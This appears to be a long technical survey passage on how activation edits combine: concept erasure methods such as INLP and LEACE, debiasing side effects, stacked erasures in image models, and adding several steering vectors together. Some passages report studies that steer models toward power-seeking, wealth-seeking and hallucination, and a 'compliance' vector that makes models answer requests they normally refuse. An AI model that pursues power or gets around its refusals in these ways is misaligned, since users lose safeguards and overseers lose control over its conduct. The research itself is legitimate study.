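Feshchenko (2019), in *On the optimal error bound for the first step in the method*, found the exact worst case for one cycle of three subspaces, which is 4c² when c is at most 1/4 and c when c is larger. For four or more subspaces, he found it only for small c. The table applies each bound to the three-vector example.

| Basis of the estimate | Cycles until the error is below 1% |
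|---|---|
| Original bound of Badea and colleagues | 13.3 million |
| Bound of Badea and Seifert | 4,141 |
| Feshchenko's one-cycle bound, repeated | 459 |
| Smith–Solmon–Wagner bound | 203 |
| Direct calculation | 115 |

The early bounds are useful for proving that convergence is geometric, but they greatly overstate the number of cycles needed in this case. For a handful of directions, you can easily find the actual error by calculating the product of the removals directly.

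Badea and Seifert note that no exact formula for the error in terms of the Friedrichs number is known for more than two subspaces. The number alone cannot determine the error after one pass, because that error also depends on the order of removal. For example, three directions in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90° have a Friedrichs number of 0.5 in any order. Removing them in the order listed can leave half of an activation's length, because each of the last two removals multiplies the remaining length by cos 45°. Removing the 0° and 90° directions first leaves nothing in the plane.

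*Error Bounds for the Method of Simultaneous Projections with Infinitely Many Subspaces* (2020) discusses an exact error formula for a different procedure, which applies each removal to the same activation and averages the results. For N single directions, the worst-case error after n rounds is (1 − λ/N)ⁿ. The order of the removals doesn't matter because the average treats all the subspaces alike. However, the three-vector example needs 689 rounds of three removals each.

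### What pairwise angles leave out

The signs of the cosines matter once there are three directions. If every pairwise cosine is +0.49 instead of −0.49, the pairwise Friedrichs angles are the same, but the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix become 1.98, 0.51 and 0.51. In the long run, each cycle multiplies the error by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.96 in the original example. Reversing one direction cannot turn one case into the other, because it flips the signs of two cosines and leaves the sign of the product of all three unchanged.

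Pairwise angles do give a valid bound under an extra condition. *Non-optimality of the Greedy Algorithm for subspace orderings* (Darwin, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a bound whose factor per cycle is the product of the cosines between neighbouring subspaces, including the last and the first. It requires that anything shared by two of the subspaces be shared by all of them. Removing three independent directions breaks this condition, because some activations that survive the removal of u₁ and u₂ would change if u₃ were removed. For the three-vector example, the formula would give a factor of 0.49³ = 0.12 per cycle, but the true long-run factor is 0.96.

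Even where the condition holds, the pairwise cosines do not determine the true rate. Darwin and colleagues prove that any such table of cosines between three or more subspaces can come from subspaces for which a single cycle is enough. They also show that finding the order with the best pairwise bound is as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Choosing the subspace closest to perpendicular to the current one at each step can miss the best order with as few as four subspaces. For a few edits, trying every order is feasible, and the joint projection does not require choosing an order.

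### Random directions as a baseline

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If we take one direction as a coordinate axis, the cosine of the angle between them is one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates sum to 1, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the typical angle within a degree of 90°.

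Suppose that k edits each add an independent random unit vector. Each edit shifts the readout along some other direction w by about 1/64 (0.016), with a random sign. The shifts partly cancel, so the typical total is √k/64. If each edit instead has a cosine of +0.1 with w, nothing cancels and the total is 0.1k.

| Number of edits k | Typical shift, random directions | Shift if every cosine is 0.1 |
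|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 6.4 |

An edit that added w would shift this readout by 1. If their directions are random, 64 other edits would shift it by an eighth as much. If each edit instead has a cosine of 0.1 with w, ten edits are enough to shift it by 1.

Removing random directions also causes only mild interference. For 100 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is typically about 0.7, far above the 0.02 in the three-vector example.

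Real concept directions overlap more than this, partly because related concepts tend to appear in the same texts, and prompts written to elicit different behaviours may share a format or tone. Activations may also vary mainly within a small part of the available space. If they varied equally in only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, random directions within those dimensions would have a typical cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1.

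Subtracting the same neutral average from each concept's average activation can add overlap between the resulting directions. If all these averages are perpendicular and equally long, the directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5. Adding ten such directions at unit strength raises the readout along each by 5.5, instead of by 1 as it would if the directions were perpendicular.

Subtracting the average of the ten concept averages instead would lower the pairwise cosines to −1/9, or about −0.11. But the ten directions would then sum to zero, so their Gram matrix would have an eigenvalue of zero. Any nine readouts would determine the tenth, so no edit could set all ten independently.

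## Does removing one concept undo the removal of another?

After one edit removes the first concept's direction, u, from an activation and another removes the second concept's direction, v, the readout along u is usually nonzero again. If the first removal was complete, this readout still gives a linear classifier no information about the first concept. The second concept, however, survives if the two directions overlap and both come from the unedited activations.

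### What a later edit can restore

Let Z be a label for a concept, for example 1 for texts about women and 0 for texts about men. Linear erasure changes the activations h so that no linear classifier can predict Z from them better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the mean of h is the same for every value of Z, or equivalently when every entry of h has zero covariance with Z. When Z has two values, the covariance vector Cov(h, Z) is a multiple of the difference between the two class means, so removing that direction from h linearly erases the concept.

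Adding, removing and setting all have the form h → Ph + b, where P is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The effect of such an edit on the covariance is

Cov(Ph + b, Z) = P Cov(h, Z)

If Cov(h, Z) is already zero, the right-hand side is zero for every P, so no later edit of this kind at the same layer can restore the concept.

A later edit cannot reverse a partial erasure either. If the later edit multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix P, a linear classifier with weights w on Ph gives the same output as one with weights Pᵀw on h. The edit therefore cannot let a linear classifier recover anything that wasn't already linearly recoverable.

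As an example, take u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) again, and suppose that the two concepts occur independently of each other. The average activation is zero for texts with neither concept, u for texts with only the first, v for texts with only the second, and u + v for texts with both. Removing u and then v gives these averages:

| Concepts in the text | Average readout along u | Average readout along v |
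|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.384 | 0 |
| Both | −0.384 | 0 |

The readout along u is nonzero only in texts that contain the second concept, and the first concept makes no difference to it.

### Why the second concept survives

Removing u changes the second concept's difference of means from v to v − cu, where c is the cosine similarity of u and v. Removing v then leaves

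(v − cu) − (1 − c²)v = −c(u − cv)

This vector has length |c|√(1 − c²). With c = 0.6 the length is 0.48, so almost half of the original distance between the averages remains. The vector is perpendicular to v, so the readout along v does not show it.

The second removal destroys no information. After the first removal, every activation is perpendicular to u. Since v is not perpendicular to u, no two different activations differ by a multiple of v, so removing v never makes them the same. A linear classifier trained after both edits can therefore detect the second concept as well as one trained after the first edit alone. In the example, the second removal shrinks the gap between the averages from 0.8 to 0.48, but in that plane it shrinks the spread around the averages by the same factor. The two removals together delete only one dimension, one fewer than the joint projection.

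Such an edit can still change the model's behavior, because a later layer whose weights respond only to v will get no signal. But a newly trained probe can recover the concept, and so can an existing layer that responds to some other direction in the plane.

One way to keep the second edit from undoing the first is to fit it on activations that have already gone through the first edit. This amounts to Gram–Schmidt and brings the covariance with both concepts to zero. The other way is to fit both edits together and remove the span of the two covariance vectors.

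With more edits, each one needs refitting after all the earlier ones. If the three directions from the previous section, with pairwise cosines of −0.49, all come from the original activations, removing them in turn erases the first concept but leaves the second and third with 23% and 26% of their original differences of means.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which refits in each round by training a new linear classifier on the activations that earlier rounds have edited. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. For an attribute with two values, each classifier has a single weight vector. Its training data have no component along the earlier weight vectors, so its weight vector is perpendicular to them. The removals therefore commute, and their product is a single projection that removes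 all the directions at once.

The original experiment removed gender from GloVe word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

INLP can need many rounds because a classifier's weight vector usually differs from the difference of means. Suppose the difference of means is (1, 0) and the weight vector is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the weight vector out of the difference of means leaves (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6, so 60% of the difference remains for the next round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows that two groups can remain fairly easy to separate after such a step, and proposes removing the difference of means instead, which takes a single projection.

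Extra rounds of INLP also delete more of the model's other information. *LEACE* describes a test that used INLP to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a 2018 language model. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Deleting 17 dimensions is enough to erase all 18 parts of speech, because the differences between their average representations span at most 17 dimensions.

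### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest edit that achieves linear erasure. Its formula is

r(h) = h − S⁻¹QS(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation, S is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of S Cov(h, Z). You can read the formula from right to left:

1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Multiply by S. This is called whitening, and it gives the activations the same variance in every direction.
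3. Use Q to pick out the part that varies with the concept.
4. Undo the whitening with S⁻¹, and subtract the result from the original activation.

For a concept with two values and difference of means δ, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ÷ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Like plain removal, LEACE moves each activation along δ. Plain removal determines how far by measuring the activation along δ itself, while LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹δ, which accounts for correlations between the activation's entries. LEACE also leaves the average activation unchanged instead of moving it towards zero.

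LEACE is therefore an oblique projection in general, and it is orthogonal only in whitened space. When two LEACE edits follow one another, the S⁻¹ of the first and the S of the second cancel if both use the same covariance matrix. What remains is a product of two orthogonal projections with one whitening step before and one unwhitening step after. The results about angles still apply, but the cosine to use is

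δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂ ÷ √(δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₁ × δ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂)

The cosine after whitening can be very different from the ordinary cosine. Let δ₁ = (1, 1) and δ₂ = (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second. Whitening halves the first coordinate relative to the second, which gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. Plain removals of δ₁ and δ₂ would commute and erase both concepts, but two LEACE edits fitted on the original activations would not commute, and the second concept would keep 48% of its distance in whitened space.

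### What linear erasure leaves behind

The covariance argument applies only to linear maps, and most of a language model's layers are nonlinear. Suppose the readout along some direction is always 0 for one group, and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for another. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier finds no difference between the groups. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many neural networks do, the averages become 0 and 0.5, and a linear classifier can detect the difference again. In the GloVe experiment, a small nonlinear network recovered gender with 85% accuracy after INLP.

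Erasure that holds on average over a dataset can also fail within parts of it. *Null It Out* gives the example of a set of biographies where no linear classifier can predict gender overall, but one might still predict it among the nurses. This may explain a result from *LEACE*, which erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The gap between women and men in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158.

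To erase a concept throughout a model, *LEACE* fits a separate eraser at each layer in order, using activations that the earlier erasers have already edited. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and switching them on together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that reach later layers. For the same reason, anyone who stacks edits for two concepts at different layers should fit the edit at the later layer with the earlier one already running.

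The test of this procedure erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of models from 2023 and earlier. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model depends on part-of-speech information. An orthogonal projection that also achieves linear erasure, but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Much of the damage from the orthogonal projection must therefore come from deleting information other than parts of speech.

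### Making two concepts perpendicular

Removing a concept can destroy legitimate information as well as stereotypes. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model that uses GloVe embeddings infers "A woman sold a watch" from "A matriarch sold a watch". The model gave this inference a probability of 97% before any edit and 16% after removal of the gender direction.

OSCaR (orthogonal subspace correction and rectification) keeps both concepts and changes the angle between them. It takes one direction for gender and one for occupation, and changes word vectors only within the plane those directions span. Vectors along the gender direction stay fixed, vectors along the occupation direction rotate until they are perpendicular to the gender direction, and vectors in between rotate by intermediate amounts. If this worked perfectly, the cosine between the two concept directions would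 be zero, and later edits to one concept would not affect the other.

Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, re-estimated the concept directions after OSCaR's rotation and found that they were not perpendicular. OSCaR rotates words around the origin, which can fail when all the relevant words lie far from the origin on the same side. Their method, iterative subspace rectification (ISR), moves the centre of rotation to the middle of the four word groups that define the two concepts. It then repeats the process, re-estimating the directions each time. The table shows the dot product between the directions for gender and for pleasant versus unpleasant words.

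| Passes | OSCaR, repeated | ISR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

Repetition with fresh estimates is therefore not enough by itself, since repeated OSCaR moved the two directions further from perpendicular.

ISR also did best on the Word Embedding Association Test, which scores the association between two pairs of word groups from about −2 to 2, where 0 means no association. The original score for gender and pleasantness was 0.610. ISR reduced it to 0.026 and INLP to 0.475, while removing the gender direction raised it to 0.825. These scores use the same words that defined the concepts. On held-out words, ISR's advantage was much smaller and sometimes disappeared. For example, ISR lowered the score for gender and career versus family from 0.908 to 0.373, but INLP lowered it to 0.184.

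### Removing several biases

A master's thesis, *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, used INLP to remove gender and a three-way race attribute. It compared removing them one after the other, in both orders, with two ways of removing them together. Removing them together tended to give moderate results, while removing them one after the other tended to give either very good or very poor results, depending on the order.

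The second round of INLP cannot have restored linear information about the first attribute, so the effect of order must have another cause. INLP often stops before erasure is complete, and the directions it removes for the second attribute depend on what the first run left. The thesis also measured association scores and performance on other tasks, which can get worse even when less linear information remains.

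Association scores can get worse because they use cosine similarity, which divides by the length of a vector. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, study this effect in models that represent images and text in the same space. They define bias as the difference between a query's cosine similarities to two groups. If a removal deletes a subspace C, the bias on any concept perpendicular to C grows by the factor

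length before removal ÷ length after removal

Removing concept C from a query vector doesn't change its dot products with concepts perpendicular to C, but it shortens the vector, so the cosines with those concepts grow. If the query has a cosine of 0.6 with its own projection onto C, the remaining length is 0.8 of the original and every perpendicular bias grows by 25%. Stacking removals makes this worse. Ten perpendicular removals that each delete 5% of the original squared length would leave 71% of the length, and the remaining biases would grow by 41%. For concepts that overlap with C, the dot product also changes, which can raise or lower the bias.

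Language models usually rescale activations before a layer processes them, so removing one concept could also amplify that layer's readouts of other concepts. The effect would be small if the removed part made up little of the activation's length.

Gerych and colleagues propose a rotation that avoids the shrinkage. It replaces the removed part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group, for example to "indoors" and "outdoors". This leaves biases on perpendicular concepts unchanged. However, equal similarity is a weaker guarantee than linear erasure provides, because the length of the replacement vector can differ systematically between groups, and a classifier could use that difference.

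A single edit can also affect biases it doesn't target. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each edit targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias, and they measured all four. Their score combines how much a model prefers stereotypes with how well it tells sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. The score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests on other biases.

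A drop in this score can mean less coherence instead of more bias. The study's two projection methods were also at a disadvantage because they computed each bias direction from the final layer's activations but removed it at the layer before, or at all of the last five layers. They reduced the targeted stereotypes in only 35% and 42.5% of runs, so the study provides little evidence of what a well-fitted eraser would do.

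Side effects can also be helpful. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing three models only for gender and race also improved their scores for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. If two stereotypes share a direction, removing one should weaken the other, but the shortening effect counteracts this. Which effect is larger will depend on the model and the pair of biases.

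### A comparison with image models

Researchers have stacked far more erasures in image generators than in language models. These experiments mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Cross-attention layers feed the text prompt into this process, and many concept erasure methods edit those layers to stop the model from drawing a concept, such as a certain cartoon character.

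Some of these methods use the joint projection. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies Gram–Schmidt to all the target concepts' vectors and removes their span. *CASteer* (2025) also makes its steering vectors perpendicular to each other before using them. It erased Snoopy and nudity together, and Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, about as well as it erased each alone.

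Erasure is less consistent with more concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erased five concepts together. The erasure rate was at least 89.5% for three of them but only 65% for nudity and 67% for churches, and the average was notably lower than for single erasures. According to *TRACE* (2025), training on all the concepts together can cause interference between similar ones, and fine-tuning for one concept after another can let the first one return. The covariance argument does not rule out this return, because fine-tuning can change the whole model in nonlinear ways.

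The longest sequences come from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, who erased 100 celebrities one at a time. In their analysis, each edit adds a matrix αβᵀ to the weights. It responds to the component of a prompt p along β and writes a multiple of α to the output. After N edits, the squared size of the total change is

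sum over all pairs i, j of (βᵢ·p)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·p)

The middle factors are the entries of a Gram matrix. Only N terms remain if the α vectors are perpendicular, but there can be N² terms if they overlap, and unwanted changes to unrelated prompts then add up quickly.

Each edit was also designed to replace a celebrity with a generic "person", so any prompt with a component along "person" could set off all 100 edits. Wu and colleagues tested two remedies. One stops edits from responding to "person", and the other makes each new edit's output perpendicular to the main output directions of earlier edits. The table shows the results after 100 erasures. Image distance measures how much images for unrelated prompts differ from the unedited model's.

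| Version | Image distance | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| Standard method | 107.2 | 0.3% | 54.4% |
| With perpendicular outputs | 59.7 | 1.5% | 63.7% |
| With "person" protected | 48.6 | 3.5% | 65.2% |
| With both | 46.2 | 3.5% | 65.9% |

Protecting the shared replacement helped more than making the outputs perpendicular, and adding the second remedy to the first brought little further gain.

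In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased "couch" by erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing the variants one by one suppressed couches much better than erasing them all at once. This seems to contradict the linear theory, in which a joint projection should remove at least as much as a sequence of projections.

The difference arises partly because the variants all combine the same object with a few sizes, colours and materials, so every step of the sequence targets the couch again. Several of the methods also balance redirecting the targets against preserving other concepts, rather than using a projection, so a single step may remove only part of what the variants share. If each step removed half of the remaining couch component, one joint step would leave 50%, whereas six sequential steps would leave 1.6%.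 Each step also starts from the weights that the previous one produced, which amounts to refitting.

The sequence may also suppress couches by damaging the model in general. Saha and colleagues compared the two approaches by how often the target still appeared, which also falls if the model can no longer draw anything properly. Three of their six methods, UCE, RECE and ESD, were also in the celebrity experiment. After 100 successive edits with UCE or RECE, the model produced no recognisable pictures of the erased celebrities or of those it was meant to keep. With ESD, the recognition rate for the celebrities it was meant to keep fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

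## Do steering vectors added together keep their separate effects?

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation at a layer by the same vector, so unlike removing a direction, it doesn't erase what another edit added. Two steering vectors added at the same layer give the same activations in either order. They can still strengthen, weaken or even reverse each other's effects, because each one changes the readout along every direction it overlaps with.

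### Cross-talk

Let u and v be directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Adding αu + βv changes the readouts by

Along u: α + βc

Along v: β + αc

The terms βc and αc are cross-talk, and they can be large in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors for five conversational tones at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both at strength 1 raises each readout by 1.46. The concise and expert vectors had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both at strength 1 raises each readout by 0.55.

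Differences of means also vary in length. If one vector has length p along u and the other has length q along v, adding both changes the readout along u by p + qc. This is negative when c is below −p/q, so a long vector can reverse the effect of a short one. Among vectors for personality traits in the same model, Ghasemi and colleagues found lengths that differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer. At that ratio, the longer vector reverses the shorter one's effect if their cosine is below −0.36. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the imbalance, but you still have to tune the strengths together, because changing α also changes the readout along v.

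Some studies average their vectors instead of summing them. The average of five perpendicular vectors moves each readout only a fifth as far as that readout's own vector would, so a weak effect after averaging is not evidence of interference.

### Setting two readouts in turn

When edits set readouts to target values, the result depends on their order, because the size of each shift depends on the current activation. The activations that meet each target form a flat set called an affine plane. Applying two such edits in turn projects the activation onto one plane and then the other. This is one sweep of alternating projections, which is the Kaczmarz method with two equations.

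Suppose c = 0.87 (an angle of about 30°) and both readouts start at 0. We want to set the readout along u to 1 and the readout along v to −1.

| Edits so far | Readout along u | Readout along v |
|---|---|---|
| Set u to 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Set u to 1, then v to −1 | −0.63 | −1 |
| Set v to −1 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Set v to −1, then u to 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

Whichever edit comes last hits its target, but the other readout ends up with the wrong sign. If both targets were 1, the error after one pass would be much smaller, with the first readout at 1.11. Each further cycle multiplies the error by c² = 0.76. With the opposite targets, the readout along u doesn't become positive until the third cycle and takes 20 cycles to come within 0.01 of its target.

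Thao (2026), in *A residual-iteration framework for alternating projections between affine subspaces*, shows that each sweep is a step of gradient descent, a method that reduces a quantity by repeatedly moving in the direction where it falls fastest. The quantity here is half the squared distance from a point in one plane to the other plane. It changes slowly when the planes are nearly parallel, so small angles need many sweeps. Repeated sweeps approach both targets unless u and v are parallel and the targets conflict, in which case only the last edit's target is met.

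### The cost of opposite targets

You can reach both targets in one step by solving for the two strengths. To change the readouts by a and b, add αu + βv with

α + cβ = a

cα + β = b

The coefficients on the left are the entries of the Gram matrix. The resulting shift is the shortest one that reaches both targets, and its length is

√[(a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²)]

With c = 0.87, raising both readouts by 1 requires a strength of 0.53 on each vector. The total shift has length 1.03, barely more than the length of 1 needed to raise one readout by 1. Raising one readout by 1 and lowering the other by 1 requires strengths of 7.7 and −7.7. The two vectors mostly cancel, but the remaining shift still has length 3.92.

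| Cosine c | Length to raise both by 1 | Length to raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 1.91 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.46 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| 0.87 | 1.03 | 3.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 14.1 |

A long shift may take activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B, an open chat model, towards Italian and asked it to name two types of desert. At strength 1 it answered in fluent Italian, but at strength 4 it produced a nonsensical string of mostly Italian words.

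Even perpendicular vectors share this limited range. If a model tolerates a total shift of length L, two perpendicular vectors of equal strength can each have length 0.71L, and four can each have only 0.5L. Each effect may therefore shrink as more vectors are added, even without cross-talk.

### Perpendicular vectors and later layers

Perpendicular vectors don't change each other's readouts at the layer where they are added, but later layers can combine their effects nonlinearly. Let x be the sum of the readouts along u and v, and suppose that a neuron in the next layer outputs x − 1 when x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. If both readouts start at 0 and each vector raises its own readout by 1, adding u or v alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. If the neuron instead outputs 1 − x when x is below 1 and 0 otherwise, either vector alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, and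 adding the other has no further effect.

Many transformers also rescale each activation to a standard length before attention and before the MLP, so adding one vector can reduce the readout along another even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to both. After an edit adds 5u, rescaling to length 1 gives a readout along u of 5/√125 ≈ 0.45. Adding 5v as well lowers that readout to 5/√150 ≈ 0.41. With five perpendicular vectors of length 5, it falls to 0.33, about a quarter less than with one.

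Vectors at different layers can interact too. If you add u at layer 10 and v at layer 11, the residual stream carries u forward, so any overlap between the two vectors remains. Layer 11 also receives different activations from those used to compute v. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes how to estimate steering vectors layer by layer with the earlier edits already applied, much as *LEACE* does for erasers.

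Refitting in this way usually matters less for additions than for removals. An addition shifts the averages of both groups of prompts equally, so it cancels out of their difference. It can change the difference of means at a later layer only because the layers in between are nonlinear.

### Experiments from 2024

Early experiments on stacking gave mixed results. One of the least encouraging came from van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They tested the vectors on questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. Used alone, four of the vectors worked in both directions, but the sycophancy vector had a negligible effect.

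They then merged all five into one vector at layer 15. They tried eight versions, which differed in whether the vectors were summed or averaged, whether the multipliers were individually tuned, and whether the result was added or subtracted. Only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score. Some versions made the model give almost the same answer to every question.

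Placing the vectors at layers 11 to 15, one per layer, worked better. The vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking had about as much effect as they had alone, but the effects for agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less reliable. At multipliers of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

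This comparison changed the vectors' strengths as well as the layers. Half of the merged versions averaged the five vectors, which reduced each one to a fifth of its size. In the versions with tuned multipliers, when the vectors were subtracted, the largest multiplier was 5, for the sycophancy vector, which had hardly any effect alone. The other four had multipliers of at most 2. In the experiment with separate layers, all five vectors shared one multiplier.

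Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, cited this result as their reason for keeping vectors at separate layers. In Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, they combined vectors for answer format with one for length, and a vector for lowercase text with one for avoiding a given word. With each combination, the model followed both instructions better. This was a side experiment on one model, and they expected conflicting instructions to be harder to combine.

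The same work shows that a vector may not have the effect its label suggests. A vector built from requests to leave out a certain word made that word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted the vector for including it.

Adding vectors together at a single layer sometimes worked. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained each vector so that adding it made a behaviour more likely in responses and subtracting it made the behaviour less likely. They then added two pairs of these vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat, and GPT-4 rated each behaviour from 1 to 4.

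| Behaviour | No edit | Its own vector | Sum of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting a less helpful, harmless and honest goal | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

All four behaviours scored higher under the summed vector than under their own vectors. Positive cross-talk would produce this pattern, and it is plausible for power-seeking and wealth-seeking. Checking this would require the power-seeking score under the wealth-seeking vector alone. If the two effects add up, that score should be 1.67 + (2.67 − 2.38) = 1.96.

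Scalena and colleagues applied their edits much more widely, adding a vector to the output of every attention head in every layer. They steered Mistral 7B towards Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese while also making its answers either informal or unsafe. Several ways of applying the vectors produced both properties with little loss of fluency. When they put examples with both properties in the prompt, the model mostly copied the language and ignored the other property.

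No single strength suited every property. The three European languages needed little steering, whereas Chinese needed more, and even weak steering towards formal or informal text reduced fluency. Scalena and colleagues therefore adjust the strength separately for each property and each new token:

strength = min(KL(p‖p′), 2)

Here p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities without steering and with steering at strength 2, restricted to the most likely tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. If steering would hardly change the next token, the strength is close to zero. The strength usually drops sharply after the first few tokens, since a reply that has begun in Italian tends to continue in Italian. Adjusting the strength this way gave the best balance of steering and fluency in most of their two-property tests.

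### Language, conciseness and compliance

Kang and colleagues later re-examined plain addition. They noted that none of these earlier studies had traced success or failure to a specific cause, such as the choice of layer or the vectors' strength or geometry. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion.

The experiments used three kinds of steering vector. Each of the nine target languages has a language vector, which is the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text. The conciseness vector comes from prompts with and without a request to be brief. The compliance vector makes a model more likely to answer requests it would normally refuse.

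Kang and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 and tested it alone at several layers and strengths. When they combined vectors, they applied each at the layer where it had worked best across the models. The language vectors worked best in earlier layers than the other two, and almost never worked at the latest layer tested.

The combined scores measure success on every target attribute and the relevance of the reply. The table compares steering to prompting the model for the same attributes.

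| Combination | Average score against prompting | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and compliance | Higher in all four models | Widest in Llama 8B |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Wider than for language and compliance in every model |
| All three | Higher in all four models | Wider than for either pair |

Llama 70B had the largest and most consistent advantage over prompting for language and compliance. For language and conciseness, Qwen 14B did best and Llama 8B did worst.

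Prompting is a much stronger baseline for some of these attributes than for others. Chat models learn to follow a request to be brief, but they also learn to refuse harmful requests even when the user tells them to comply. Kang and colleagues mention that prompts combining all three attributes often led to refusals. Beating prompting on compliance is therefore weaker evidence of good composition than beating it on conciseness would have been.

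The cosines between the three kinds of vector were close to zero at all depths, except that language and conciseness had a slight positive cosine in late layers. This was also the less successful pair. In Qwen 32B, adding the compliance vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the compliance vector in late layers. Kang and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for the idea that vectors need to be nearly perpendicular to compose well.

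The weaker results with conciseness may have other causes. The overlap was higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may partly reflect length. The conciseness score also counts tokens, so an equally brief answer could score worse in one of those languages. In addition, the cosines compare vectors at the same layer, but the language vector was added at an earlier layer than the conciseness vector. Measuring how far the language edit moves the conciseness readout at the layer where the conciseness vector is added would test cross-talk more directly.

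Vectors for different languages overlapped far more, with cosines of about 0.6 to 1 in early layers. Each is computed by subtracting the same English average, which tends to make the cosines positive. At a cosine of 0.8, raising the readout for one language by 1 and lowering the readout for another by 1 would require a shift of length 3.2.

### Personality and writing style

Personality traits also overlap, but combining their vectors can still have predictable effects. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They added combinations of these vectors at one layer and scored the model's behaviour in scenarios based on a personality questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate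 vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

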